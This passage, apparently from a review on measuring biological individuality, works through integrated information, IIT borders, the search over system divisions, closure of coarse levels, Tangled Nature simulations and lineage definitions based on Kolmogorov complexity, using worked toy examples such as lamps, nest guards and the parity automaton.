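Measures of integrated information address the missing unity directly. Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018), in *Measuring Integrated Information*, compare six of them. The simplest takes the information that the whole system carries forward and subtracts what each part M carries forward separately:

φ = I(S′;S) − Σ I(M′;M).

The unrelated lamps score 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 and the swapping lamps score 2 − (0 + 0) = 2, as desired. A single lamp has no parts to subtract, so its score in the table is its whole A\*.

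With more than two variables, the analyst has to choose where to split the system. For the two separate pairs of swapping lamps, φ is 4 bits if the split puts one lamp from each pair on either side, because neither side's current state predicts its next state. If the split runs between the pairs, φ is 0. *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, by Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), uses a similar example of two couples to argue that the relevant split is the system's "weakest link", the one across which the parts are most independent.

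Subtracting the parts' information from the whole's goes wrong when the parts carry the same information. Two lamps that always show the same steady state score 1 − (1 + 1) = −1, so an organism could get a negative score because its cells share a genome. Stochastic interaction, another measure in the comparison, avoids negative values by adding back the information that the parts share at the same moment. But it gives a score of 1 bit to two coins that always show the same fresh toss, although neither coin nor the pair carries any information forward, so two weathervanes in the same gusty wind could pass as one individual.

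Mediano and colleagues simulated several networks of eight nodes and found that no two of the six measures agreed in every analysis. At equal overall coupling strength, a one-way ring scored highest on four of the measures, and a fully connected network scored lowest on all six. They attribute the fully connected network's low scores to the strong correlations between its nodes. A densely connected tissue could therefore score as less integrated than a one-way ring.

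### Causal borders

Integrated information theory (IIT) offers a complete procedure for drawing boundaries. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* presents it as a theory of consciousness, but one can use its borders without accepting that they enclose anything conscious. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues (2023), in *System Integrated Information*, set out the calculation, which runs as follows:

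1. Choose a candidate set of units and hold everything outside it in its current state.
2. Put the candidate into each of its possible states, with equal weight. If its actual present state leads to some next state with probability p, and that next state has an average probability of p₀ over all present states, the information about it is p log₂(p/p₀). Keep the next state for which this is largest, and find the most strongly indicated previous state in a similar way.
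3. Cut the candidate into parts by replacing the signals between them with noise. Measure how much weaker the link to the next state and the link to the previous state become, and keep the smaller loss.
4. Try every cut. The weakest is the one with the smallest loss relative to the number of possible connections it severs, a correction that stops small cuts from winning automatically. The uncorrected loss at that cut is the candidate's integrated information, φ<sub>s</sub>.
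5. Try every candidate. Draw a border around the one with the highest φ<sub>s</sub>, discard all candidates that overlap it, and repeat with the remaining units.

Each steady lamp has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 1 bit. The unrelated pair has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0 because a cut between the lamps removes nothing, so each lamp gets its own border. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025), which revises the measure, also treats a single unit as irreducible by definition. The border encloses both swapping lamps because neither affects its own next state.

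The procedure also solves the problem of growth. Marshall and colleagues applied it to eight units, five of which form a loop. As they assembled the loop one unit at a time, the set's information about its own next and previous states kept rising. φ<sub>s</sub> stayed low for the first four units, because each of those sets had a weak point, and rose substantially only with the fifth. Adding any of the other three units lowered it again. The procedure ultimately divided the eight units into the loop (φ<sub>s</sub> = 0.12), a single unit that strongly influenced itself (0.49) and a noisy pair (0.06).

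Yet a border around the most integrated set may enclose a tissue instead of an organism. In another of their examples, four units form two tight pairs with weaker links between them. The whole has a φ<sub>s</sub> of 0.15, but the same formula gives 0.24 for either pair alone, so the procedure draws a border around each pair and rejects the whole. It could likewise split an animal into its organs if they were tightly knit but loosely connected to each other. The ban on overlap also conflicts with the idea that individuals can contain individuals. Marshall and colleagues allow that lower peaks may still mark biologically interesting systems, which would restore nesting but weaken the claim to a single correct border.

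Sense organs fall outside the individual here too. In *A macro agent and its actions*, Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020) applied an earlier version of the theory to a simulated agent that catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others. Its network has two sensors, three hidden units and two motors, and the border encloses only the hidden units. Signals only leave the sensors and only enter the motors, and any set with a part connected in only one direction scores zero. Albantakis and colleagues accept that the sensors and motors are technically part of the environment. This is a serious drawback for a biologist who wants to know where an animal ends.

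Borders can also appear or disappear as the surroundings change state. The lamp described earlier will be on next only if both it and an outside switch are on now. The lamp keeps its own state while the switch is on, and its φ<sub>s</sub> is 1 bit. When the switch is off, the lamp turns off regardless of its current state, and its φ<sub>s</sub> is 0.

### Over a million divisions

As Bourrat points out, n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 divisions into system and environment, since each variable can go on either side but neither side may be empty. There are 6 divisions for 3 variables, 1,022 for 10 and 1,048,574 for 20. An integration measure also requires searching each candidate system for its weakest cut. Counting only cuts into two parts and ignoring their direction, 20 variables give about 1.7 billion combinations of candidate and cut. If cuts into any number of parts are allowed, the full set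 of 20 variables alone can be cut in about 52 trillion ways.

IIT's own calculations require even more computation, and exact results exist mainly for tiny systems. *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information* covers 2,032 random networks with at most six nodes each. The standard software, described by Mayner, Marshall and colleagues (2018) in *PyPhi*, could not exhaustively analyse the 43 logic gates that make up the hidden units of the block-catching agent. Albantakis and colleagues therefore used the rule about one-way connections to exclude larger sets, and acknowledge that some smaller set within the 43 might score higher. *Upper bounds for integrated information* (Zaeemzadeh and Tononi, 2024) derives limits that might reduce the computation further.

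The general method that takes the least computation is a greedy search, in which the analyst adds whichever variable improves the score most at each step. Growing a system from one variable to 20 this way takes 190 evaluations, or 3,800 if the analyst tries every starting point. But an analyst who stops at the first failure to improve can miss groups whose unity appears only when they are complete. In the loop of five units, for example, most of the rise in φ<sub>s</sub> came with the last unit. It is safer to continue to the full set and then look for peaks.

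*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (Kitazono, Kanai and Oizumi, 2018) describes a better way to find the weakest cut. It uses Queyranne's algorithm, which needs a number of evaluations proportional to the cube of the number of variables. The algorithm is exact for submodular measures, which roughly means that a variable adds less to a large set than to a small one. Kitazono and colleagues found that it also worked almost perfectly for two measures that are not submodular.

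*Information Integration In Large Brain Networks* (2017) instead uses spectral clustering, which groups nodes by the correlations between their activity. This method found the exact weakest cut in brain-like networks of 14 to 16 nodes and can handle much larger ones. However, it looks for parts of roughly equal size, which suits a brain but would work poorly for finding one small organism in a large environment.

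Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, carried out a full search on real data, using brain scans of 352 people. With 232 brain regions, there are about 7 × 10⁶⁹ possible divisions. They made the problem manageable in four steps:

1. They estimated the transfer entropy between every pair of regions, in each direction.
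2. They discarded links that were not significant against records shuffled in blocks, and then kept only the strongest, at densities of 5%, 10% and 20% of all possible links.
3. For any cut, they added up the links in each direction and took the smaller total as the strength of the connection.
4. They kept every group of regions whose weakest cut was stronger than that of any larger group containing it.

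The last step allows cores within cores, as a theory of nested individuals requires. On the examples above, the method correctly keeps the unrelated lamps apart but misses the swapping lamps and the ring. Taguchi and colleagues count only how much one region improves a prediction of a second region based on the second's own last ten readings, and each lamp in those two groups can be predicted perfectly from its own past. The method would find both groups if it used only the latest reading. Either way, it cannot recognise a single steady lamp, because it ignores the information a variable carries about itself. It also measures influences one pair at a time, so it misses any that appear only when variables are considered together, as under the exclusive-or rule.

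### Checking that the best boundary is stable

A search always returns some best boundary, even in pure noise. If an analyst tests a million boundaries at the 5% level, about 50,000 will pass on average even if no real boundary exists, so testing only the best one proves little. The analyst should choose the boundary on one part of the data and score it on another, or repeat the entire search on shuffled records and compare the best scores. Repeating the search on resampled records also shows how often each variable falls inside the boundary, which is more informative than reporting a single boundary.

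The neighbouring boundaries also matter. With 20 variables, only 20 boundaries differ from the best-scoring one by a single variable. If several of them score almost as well, the data support a core with an uncertain edge. Sometimes the uncertainty comes from the definition itself. *On the non-uniqueness problem in integrated information theory* re-examines three linked components in a model of the yeast cell cycle, which an earlier study had identified as integrated with a score of 0.09 bits. The version of IIT the earlier study used allowed 244 different values, from 0 to 0.83 bits, and at 0 the border disappears. Marshall and colleagues' newer version includes rules for breaking the ties that allow multiple values.

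An analyst should also vary whatever setting the method depends on, such as the density of links or the penalty per variable. *Individuality from information and intervention* tests whether splits persist over a wide range of settings, but passing that test shows only that the result does not depend on the setting. Take the steady lamp and the unrelated coin that someone occasionally turns over, with a fixed penalty per variable. The two are wrongly counted as one individual at any penalty below 0.53 bits, a wider range than the 0.53 to 1 bit over which the lamp stands alone.

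## Comparing levels, from single species to groups of species

An ant and its colony can both be individuals, but it is harder to say which is more individual. Comparing raw scores cannot answer this, because the formulas determine in advance which way the scores can change between levels. An analyst can move up a level in two ways, by adding parts or by dropping detail. Adding parts, for example by scoring ten ants together instead of one, never lowers A\*. Dropping detail, for example by recording how many ants are foraging instead of which ones, never raises it.

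Suppose an ant nest has two entrances with two guards at each, and one of the four guards is on duty each day. Duty stays at the same entrance from one day to the next with probability 0.9, and a coin toss picks one of the two guards there. A record of which ant is on duty has an entropy of 2 bits and a record of only the entrance has 1 bit, but A\* is 0.53 bits for both. Dividing A\* by entropy gives 0.53 for the entrance and 0.27 for the ant, so the coarser description scores higher only when the scale favors discarding noise, as this ratio does.

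Comparing levels requires both a common scale and a reason to treat the higher level as more than a different resolution. Jost (2015), in *Object oriented models vs. data analysis*, distinguishes scales from levels. A scale is a resolution of measurement, such as micrometres or metres, that researchers can choose more or less freely. A level is a description with regularities of its own. In one of his examples, four equations for a whole nerve cell accurately reproduce the nerve impulse, although the cell's ion channels open and close at random and networks of cells need quite different models.

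### The Tangled Nature simulations

Rajpal and colleagues compared single species with groups in Tangled Nature, an established computer model of evolution. Each species has a genome of ten binary digits, which allows 1,024 species. Any possible interaction between two species exists with probability 0.25 and has a random strength between −1 and 1, so two species may help each other, compete, or live as predator and prey. The model has no built-in groups. At each step it does the following:

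1. It picks an organism at random and kills it with probability 0.2.
2. It picks another at random, which produces an offspring with a probability that depends on the fitness of its species.
3. It flips each digit of the offspring's genome with a fixed probability, the mutation rate. Any flip makes the offspring a member of a different species.

The fitness of species i is

H<sub>i</sub> = (k/N) Σ J<sub>ij</sub> n<sub>j</sub> − μN,

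where n<sub>j</sub> is the population of species j, J<sub>ij</sub> is its effect on species i, N is the total population, k is 33 and μ is 1/143. The probability of reproducing is 1/(1 + e<sup>−H<sub>i</sub></sup>). The first term is the average influence of the other organisms, and the second is the cost of crowding. If the influences on a species cancel out, it breaks even at a total population of about 200, ignoring mutation. A much larger ecosystem can therefore last only if its species help each other on balance.

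In a typical run, a few species form a community that stays stable for many generations. Then a new mutant disrupts it, and the ecosystem reorganises until another stable community forms. Reorganisation takes longer at higher mutation rates. At a rate of 0.05, 40% of offspring belong to a different species from their parent, and stable communities no longer form.

Rajpal and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times at each mutation rate, for 100,000 generations per run. Because the ecosystem keeps changing, they estimated the probabilities across runs at the same generation. The system was a list of the populations of K species, with K from 1 to 15, and the environment was the total population of all other species. Their main score was A\* divided by K.

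| Mutation rate | Group size with the highest score per species |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.04 | 3 |
| 0.042 and 0.045 | 1 |
| Beyond about 0.05 | None, as the scores fall to zero |

At low mutation rates, all group sizes from 3 to 9 outscored single species. This advantage had nearly disappeared at mutation rates of 0.03 and 0.04. High-scoring groups of six had very one-sided interactions, with a conspicuous predator and prey. To test whether this structure mattered, the team ran a neutral version in which all species affected each other with the same weight. In this version, groups larger than pairs showed no advantage.

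### What dividing by group size does

A simple predator-prey model shows how a group can score higher than its members. Suppose prey are plentiful next year exactly when predators are scarce this year, and predators are plentiful next year exactly when prey are plentiful this year. The pair then repeats a four-year cycle. For either species alone, a plentiful year is followed equally often by a plentiful year and a scarce one, so A\* is 0. Together, the two species' current states determine both of their states next year, which gives 2 bits, or 1 bit per species.

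A group's score per species exceeds the average score of its members exactly when the whole carries forward more information than the members do separately. Dividing by group size is therefore closely related to φ, which subtracts what the parts predict. Rajpal and colleagues introduced the division to correct for the bias that comes with more variables. But with 10,000 runs and an estimator that assumes normal distributions, that bias should be only about 0.003 bits for six species, so the division matters mainly for other reasons.

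The measure's treatment of shared information could explain why single species score higher than groups at high mutation rates. At a rate of 0.042, the ecosystem spends half its time settled and half reorganising, and the estimate pools runs in both conditions. A species' population may indicate which condition its run is in, and that condition usually lasts into the next generation. This can add up to 1 bit to a single species' score. It can also add up to 1 bit to the score of a group of six, but dividing by the number of species reduces that to 0.17 bits each. Rajpal and colleagues interpret the reversal as a trade-off in which species become more predictable as their groups lose cohesion. They may be right, but pooling the two kinds of run could produce the same reversal. Scoring settled and reorganising runs separately would distinguish the two explanations.

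The choice of species could also affect the comparison. *Mutual information in the Tangled Nature Model* (2009) divides the model's ecosystems into a core of viable keystone species and a periphery of mutants that cannot sustain themselves. Rajpal and colleagues ranked groups by the populations of their members and sampled at most 100,000 groups of each size. That limit is high enough to include all 1,024 single species, but only a small fraction of the more than 10<sup>15</sup> possible groups of six. The average for groups may therefore mostly reflect the core, while the average for single species includes more of the periphery. Comparing each group with its own members would avoid this mismatch.

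The comparison also uses only one generation of history. In the boom-and-bust cycle, an observer who knows the last two years of the prey's record can predict the next year without looking at the predators. With that much history, single species and the pair tie at 1 bit per species. Some of the advantage of groups in Tangled Nature could also disappear with more history.

The neutral version is the best evidence that the advantage at low mutation rates is more than an artefact, because the same scoring procedure found no large groups in that version. The team also reports that the other two individuality scores, which take the environment into account, confirm the result. This check is limited because the environment is represented by a single total. If a seventh species eats one of the six, the total may hardly change, in which case nC will miss most of that species' influence. It seems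 likely that groups of interacting species carry forward information that their members do not carry separately. The best group size and the reversal near 0.042 are less certain. Rajpal and colleagues want better normalisation before anyone compares scores across datasets.

### Does self-prediction show selection on groups?

In 2014 Krakauer and colleagues wrote that the degree of individuality becomes "a measure of the action of an evolutionary or adaptive process". Rajpal and colleagues similarly argue that their groups imply selection for persistence at the group level, meaning that a pattern of interactions can spread or survive because it lasts, even if groups never reproduce. As evidence, they note that each reorganisation replaces the species, while interactions within the surviving communities become more mutually helpful over time.

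This account of the model is plausible, but the scores do not establish it. They measure how well a group's current populations predict its populations one generation later. Selection requires that differences in how groups are organised cause differences in how long they last or how much they reproduce. The boom-and-bust pair has the highest possible score although nothing has selected it, and a group in steady decline can also be highly predictable until it dies out. The simulations could test the account directly by checking whether, among groups of the same size and total population, those with higher scores survive longer before the next reorganisation.

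*The Informational Model of the Holobiont* (2026) measures selection on hosts together with their microbes. It uses the Jeffreys divergence between the frequencies p before selection and q after it, which is Σ (q − p) log₂(q/p). If two equally common kinds of host-and-microbe combination change to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.6 bits. If the frequencies stay the same, it is zero, however well each combination maintains its state. A community that selection shaped in the past but no longer changes could therefore have a high A\* and a divergence of zero. The divergence is the sum of change among higher-level sets, change within their groups, and a term that couples the levels.

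An earlier attempt to find selection on groups in the same model used transfer entropy. In *Tangled Nature* (2018), an overview, Henrik Jensen reasons that if selection acts only on organisms, information should flow only upwards, from organisms to the group. Downward flow would indicate adaptation by the group. Early stable periods showed mostly upward flow. Even a strong downward flow would have been hard to interpret, because analysts compute any group-level variable from the members, so its information about one species' future may come from the other species. Crowding could also produce downward flow without any adapted group, since a larger total population lowers every organism's fitness.

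Selection on groups depends on what one counts, which is part of the difficulty. Bourrat compares a group whose eight offspring cells form two new groups with another whose six offspring cells form three. The first does better if one counts cells, and the second does better if one counts groups. The standard equations for selection at several levels do not resolve this, because they require a division into groups to be chosen beforehand. Bourrat sees the individuality scores as a possible way to choose that division.

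### Bourrat's two tests for a new level

Bourrat applies the idea to evolutionary transitions in individuality, such as the origin of multicellular organisms from single cells. In the scenario he considers, the surroundings at first hold the cells together in groups, like a scaffold. If the scaffold disappeared early on, the groups would fall apart. Over many generations the groups take over its role. As this begins, the cells should gain more causal control over their surroundings. To decide whether a new level has formed, he proposes two tests based on causal individuality Â, the score for states set by intervention:

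1. Â divided by entropy must be at least as high for the group as it was for the cell before the transition.
2. Â for the group must vary little when an experimenter imposes different states on the group's environment.

Suppose a cell has an entropy of 1 bit and an Â of 0.53 bits. A group with an entropy of 3 bits and an Â of 1.2 bits carries more than twice as much information forward, but it fails the first test because its ratio of Â to entropy is 0.4, below the cell's 0.53. It would pass if its Â rose to 1.6 bits. The second test excludes groups that still depend on their scaffold, as the lamp depends on an outside switch. The lamp's Â is 1 bit while the switch is on and 0 while it is off.

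The second test is useful only together with the first, because a system that shows a fresh coin toss passes the second perfectly, with an Â of 0 in every environment. The two tests can also conflict. The push-button lamp passes the second test because its Â is 1 bit whenever an experimenter holds its button in either state, but it fails the first because its Â is 0 when someone presses the button half the time at random.

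More seriously, unrelated individuals pass both tests as a group. After dividing by entropy, the two steady lamps in different cities have the same ratio as one lamp, and no change in the surroundings affects it, so the pair qualifies as a new level. Requiring the group to carry forward more information than its members do separately, as Rajpal and colleagues' groups seem to, would exclude the lamps.

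Bourrat also points out that dividing by entropy lets a system with very few states score high, so he suggests requiring a minimum entropy, which the observer would have to choose. Another weakness is that Â cannot distinguish an organism from one of its tissues or from half of it. He tentatively suggests recognising individuals only at the coarsest description for which Â is highest on a given timescale. This would exclude half-organisms, but with normalised scores it would also favour the pair of lamps over either lamp.

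### When a coarse description predicts itself

Another way to recognise a level is to ask whether its description leaves out anything relevant to its own future. Let X be the detailed state and Y a coarser description that one can compute from it. The coarse level is closed if

I(Y′;X|Y) = 0.

This is the formula for nC, except that the details inside the system replace the environment outside it. When the quantity is above zero, it measures how much information about the coarse future comes from those details.

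The nest guards make this concrete. Suppose duty is at the north entrance and either of its two guards is equally likely to have it. If both would pass duty to the south entrance the next day with probability 0.3, knowing which guard is on duty doesn't help predict the entrance, and the leak is 0. Now suppose one guard passes it on with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.3, so a record of the entrance alone looks the same from one day to the next. But the leak is now the uncertainty of a 0.3 chance minus the average uncertainty of the other two:

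0.88 − (0.47 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.15 bits.

In *Comparison between different methods of level identification*, Pfante and colleagues (2014) examined how four definitions of a closed level relate to each other. The first is the informational definition above. The second requires that summarising the detailed process before running it gives the same result as summarising it afterwards, and Bourrat's error δ is based on this comparison. The third requires a rule for the coarse states that matches the detailed rule. The fourth requires the coarse record to be memoryless, meaning that once its present state is known, earlier states do not help predict its future. Jost, one of the researchers, explains that informational closure implies the other three, but a memoryless record does not imply closure.

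*Closure measures for coarse-graining of the tent map* shows why by comparing such definitions on a simple chaotic rule, which takes a number between 0 and 1 and doubles its distance from the nearer end. If one records only whether the number is above or below a half at each step, the record looks like tosses of a fair coin, and earlier entries don't help predict the next one. But the exact number determines the next entry, so the leak is 1 bit.

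Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare closed levels to software. A program that adds two numbers gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons are doing. As Rosas told Quanta Magazine, "All the details below the macro are not helpful for predicting the macro." The team distinguishes closure for prediction, for control and for computation. Closure for control requires that any difference in the detailed past that matters to the coarse future also appears in the coarse past. They prove that this is equivalent to closure for prediction. For coarse-grainings of the present state, they also prove that both imply closure for computation, but closure for computation does not imply either of them.

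The equivalence supports conclusions about real interventions only if the detailed description includes everything that matters. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) similarly warns that a description that works at historical frequencies may fail from other starting points. For example, if the restless guard is on duty only 1% of the time, the leak falls from 0.15 to 0.007 bits, and an analyst might well treat the entrance as a closed level. But if someone put that guard on duty every day, the chance of a change of entrance would rise from about 0.1 to 0.5. A safer standard is closure for every possible starting distribution, which mathematicians call strong lumpability.

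### A closed level need not be an individual

Rosas and colleagues apply their theory to a gas whose molecules hop at random between two chambers. The number of molecules in the left chamber is a closed level, because its chance of rising or falling depends only on the number, not on which molecules are there. Few people would call that gas an individual. Pure noise is closed too, because no detail helps predict it. *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, similarly finds it unclear how closure relates to the appearance of anything new.

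The species level in Tangled Nature is closed by construction. Organisms of the same species are interchangeable, so a list of species populations predicts its own future as well as a list of every organism would. Rajpal and colleagues therefore lost no predictive information by counting species instead of organisms. Their groups are longer lists of the same populations, which add species without dropping detail. The scores do not show whether a group has a shorter description that predicts its own future.

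The total population is the obvious candidate for such a description, and it works better in the neutral version than in the full model. If the equal weight also applies within a species, every organism in the neutral version has the same chance of reproducing, and that chance depends only on the total, so the total is exactly closed. *Bottom-up versus top-down control and the transfer of information* (2018) uses a form of the model in which a species has no effect on itself, so closure would not be exact there. In the full model, the total is not closed in general because it leaves out which species are present and how they interact. Closure thus favours the version in which no large groups emerged. It indicates that one can ignore the differences between parts, whereas a high score per species can come from parts with different roles, such as predator and prey.

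### Several levels at once

Closed levels can be nested, as Krakauer and colleagues want individuals to be. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, a walker moves at random on a network made of tightly linked communities. The walker's position is one level, its community is a second, and the size of that community is a third. Each level's future can be predicted from its own past, without information from the levels below.

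One can also calculate a closed level's share of the information that the whole system carries forward. For example, in a ring of ten cells, each cell might be on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. The whole ring then carries forward 10 bits. The number of cells that are on stays odd or stays even, because each cell counts towards exactly three next states. This parity forms a closed level that carries 1 of the 10 bits.

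Counting closed levels can overstate the number of distinct ones. If a system contains two exact copies of a process, each copy is closed, and so is any noise. Rosas and colleagues therefore build the simplest model that predicts each level as well as possible, and treat levels with the same model as equivalent. This puts noise in the same class as a description that never changes. It also reduces the number of candidates, which matters because even a ten-state system has 115,975 possible coarse-grainings.

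*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) describes a way to find some closed levels without searching every possible level. If exchanging certain states leaves a memoryless system's dynamics unchanged, then a description that doesn't distinguish those states is closed. Larger sets of such exchanges give coarser levels, with the finer levels from smaller sets nested inside them. In an ant colony, for example, if all foragers behaved alike, one could count them without tracking each one. Real foragers differ in age and experience, so their number would be closed only approximately, and the size of the leak would indicate how good the approximation was.

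Rosas tested the idea on networks of 400 simulated neurons that had stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. One closed level records which letter the network is recalling, regardless of orientation. A finer closed level also records whether the letter is mirrored. Such levels predicted their own state 250 steps later substantially better than random coarse-grainings with the same number of states. Matching the number of states is a useful control for any comparison of levels, because a difference in the results then can't be due merely to one level having more states than the other.

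Even so, one level can be better than another in some respects and worse in others. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) therefore defines emergence as the improvement of a specified property under a specified coarse-graining. In one example, merging the 450 nodes of a network into 9 communities improves all three measures of cohesion. In another network, an equally coarse merger worsens all three. In a third example, merging the corners of a polygon improves one measure of symmetry but worsens another.

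## Following individuals through copying, division and merger

The individuality scores compare the present and next states of the same set of variables, but anything that moves or replaces its material leaves those variables behind. Suppose each lamp in a ring of ten starts on or off by a coin toss, then takes on the state of its left-hand neighbour every second. Three adjacent lamps have an A\* of 2 bits over one second, because two of their three states are still within the group. Over three seconds their A\* is 0, because the whole pattern has left the group. If an observer shifts the group one lamp to the right every second, its A\* stays at 3 bits.

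*Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation* (Biehl, Ikegami and Polani, 2016) argues that no fixed set of variables can keep track of a bacterium. In a model that tracks every particle, the particles that start in the bacterium end up drifting through the water, because the bacterium exchanges them for others. In a model that records what is at each point in space, the bacterium swims away from the points it first occupied. Even a set of variables that changes over time is correct for only some of the possible histories, because the bacterium could have turned left instead of right.

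Biehl and colleagues say that the 2014 preprint by Krakauer and colleagues reassigns variables at each step, but not from one history to another. Even the reassignment at each step seems overstated, because the preprint's formulas for enlarging a system add the same variable to its present and its next state.

Copying causes a different problem. Krakauer and colleagues suggest testing whether an organism is still the same one by checking if the information it passes forward is close to the maximum. If a cell divides into two identical daughters, both count as continuations of the parent under this test, and each also counts as a continuation of the other.

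### Whole histories as patterns

Biehl and colleagues treat the entire life of a thing as one pattern in space and time. A pattern x lists particular cells of a grid at particular moments, with the state of each, and it can list different cells at different moments. They divide the pattern into parts x<sub>b</sub> and calculate

log [p(x) / Π p(x<sub>b</sub>)],

which is positive if the parts occur together more often than they would by chance. The pattern is integrated if the result is positive for every possible division. For example, if a steady lamp is on in half of all histories, the pattern "on now and on next" gives log₂ (½ ÷ ¼), or 1 bit. Two unrelated lamps that are both on give 0 when the division runs between them, so they do not form an integrated pattern. Biehl and colleagues expect organisms to be more tightly integrated in space than rocks, because half a rock is still a rock,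 whereas half a bacterium is rare.

They tested the idea on the Game of Life, a cellular automaton in which a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and stays on if two or three are. The grid had only 4 × 4 cells, with opposite edges joined, and each pattern covered three time steps. They checked only the division into single cells, so a positive result was necessary for integration but not sufficient.

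In one history with a moving figure, the highest-scoring pattern found with 14 cells at each step scored 54.4. It used different cells at different steps, as a moving thing should. When the starting grid was shifted down by one cell, the original cells scored only 39.8, while the cells one place lower scored 54.4.

This is weak evidence. The second 54.4 had to match the first, because moving everything by one cell makes no difference on a grid with joined edges. Since the pattern had to include 14 of the 16 cells, the search only determined which two to leave out at each step. Biehl and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They had hoped to find well-known patterns, but larger grids quickly become impractical. A 4 × 4 grid has 65,536 possible states, and a 6 × 6 grid has about 69 billion.

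The definition also fails to separate copies. If a cell passes the same randomly chosen state to two daughters, the daughters match in every history, so together they form an integrated pattern, however far apart they are. Each daughter's own history is also an integrated pattern, and the definition doesn't identify when one individual became two.

### Lineages that carry changes forward

In *Individuality from information and intervention* (November 2026), Konstantin Doubrovinski starts from the problem of copies. His solution is to change one copy and see whether the other responds. He proposed the approach and directed the work, and the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the theorems.

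The definitions use Kolmogorov complexity instead of entropy. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. Complexity can also be measured relative to a second string, as the length of the shortest program that prints the first string when given the second. If the second string is a copy of the first, that program is tiny. Unlike entropy, which needs a set of histories, Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single object. The unvarying boulder has zero entropy, but describing its shape may still take a long program.

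A lineage is a sequence of regions, one for each time step, that meets two conditions for some number of bits k:

1. Continuity: a program of at most k bits can compute the contents of each region from those of the next, and the other way round.
2. Integrity: if an experimenter replaces the contents of an earlier region, one can recover the replacement from a later region with at most k extra bits. This has to work for at least three quarters of all possible replacements. A program of at most k bits must also be able to locate the later region from the rule, the earlier region and its surroundings.

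Continuity allows everything in a lineage to change eventually, as long as it changes slowly. Continuity alone is too weak, because a window drifting through empty space also satisfies it. Integrity can rule out the empty window, because a change made inside the window need not move with it.

Two lineages belong to the same individual at a given moment if replacements in one can later be recovered from the other, directly or through other lineages. Otherwise they belong to different individuals, even if their contents are identical. The individuals form a family tree that branches at divisions and joins at mergers. Lineages that separate and later exchange material create loops in the tree, as when bacteria transfer genes to each other.

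Doubrovinski proves that a record alone is not enough to distinguish individuals. He describes two automata that produce the same record, which always contains the same two copies of a pattern. In one, every cell keeps its state. In the other, each cell has a second component that moves to the right, but this component is zero throughout the record. A change to the left copy would reach the right copy only in the second automaton.

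Knowing where changes have effects isn't enough either. Suppose two automata have cells that each hold eight bits. One automaton passes all eight to the next cell, while the other passes on only whether their sum is odd or even. A change can have effects in the same places in both, but only the first automaton passes on a pattern's variations intact.

### How one square becomes four individuals

The main theorem concerns the parity rule on a square grid, under which a cell is on next if an odd number of its four neighbours are on now. If only one cell is on at the start, then after one step its four neighbours are on and the cell itself is off. After two steps only the four cells two places north, south, east and west of the start are on, because the other cells next to a lit cell each had two or four lit neighbours. After three steps sixteen cells are on, and after four steps only four are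 on again, each four places from the start.

Any pattern in a square of side q behaves similarly. The square's contents travel outwards on four fronts. Whenever the number of steps is a power of two and at least q, each front holds an exact copy of the original square.

Doubrovinski proves that the four fronts are separate individuals by step q. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each front always contains all the information in the original square. On the eastern front, for example, the outermost column is an exact copy of the square's eastern column, because only a straight path is short enough to reach it. The next column depends on the square's second column and on the column already recovered, so one can work out the second column too, and so on across the front.
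2. The same reasoning applies to a change that someone makes in a front later on. The front carries the change forward, so it is a lineage.
3. A change spreads by at most one cell per step. The other fronts move outwards at the same speed, and from step q onwards they are too far away for the change to reach them.

A 4 × 4 square has therefore become four individuals by step 4. They stay separate from then on, even at steps such as step 5, when the fronts do not generally hold exact copies of the square.

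The division holds for every k from a fixed constant up to almost q², the number of bits in the square. Doubrovinski treats the width of this range as a degree of individuality, so larger squares divide more robustly. But the constants depend on the programming language used to measure complexity, and the range could be empty for a very small square.

The theorem gives a count of four individuals among four lineages that Doubrovinski specified in advance. He also searched by computer for every 4 × 4 window from which one can recover a 4 × 4 original. He found exactly four at most of the steps he examined, but sixteen at steps 12 and 20. At step 12 the grid contains four displaced versions of its pattern at step 4, each with four fronts. A second theorem shows that when the step number is a large enough power of two, every region that qualifies as a descendant lies mostly on one of the four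 main fronts. It remains a conjecture that a search without specified lineages would find exactly four individuals at every step from q onwards.

### Chimeras and scattered individuals

Suppose an analyst takes the eastern half of the eastern front and the western half of the western front. Together these pieces have as many cells as the original square, half of the square can be recovered from each, and a short program can locate them. Judged only by size and information, the pair is as good a descendant as a real copy, although its two pieces belong to individuals that can no longer affect each other.

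Doubrovinski calls such a pair a chimera. He excludes it by requiring the cells of a descendant to be connected, meaning that direct influences between neighbouring cells must link all of them within the region. He also requires the region to be hardly larger than necessary, which at large powers of two prevents an analyst from joining the halves with a long, thin path.

Connectedness works well for patterns on a grid, but it is a problem for individuals whose parts are scattered. Ants from one colony may be metres apart, and the faba bean virus keeps its genome segments in different cells. The definitions could still treat a colony as several connected lineages that belong to one individual. However, most changes to one ant would then have to be almost completely recoverable from another, and ants surely do not record each other's states in that much detail.

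### The ship of Theseus

In this old puzzle, carpenters replace a ship's planks one at a time while someone stores the old planks and later builds a second ship from them. Doubrovinski concludes that one individual has divided into two. On this account, the question of which ship is the original has no further answer. Before the carpenters remove the planks, a change to the original ship affects both later ships, one through the hull and the other through the planks. Afterwards, a change to either the hull or the stored planks does not affect the other.

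The repaired ship may not satisfy the definition of a lineage. If someone carves initials into a plank before the work begins, the initials go with the plank into the second ship and appear on the repaired ship only if a carpenter copies them. If the carpenters use standard planks, the repaired ship keeps no trace of changes to the original planks once all of those have been replaced. It then fails the integrity condition, even though its hull changed slowly.

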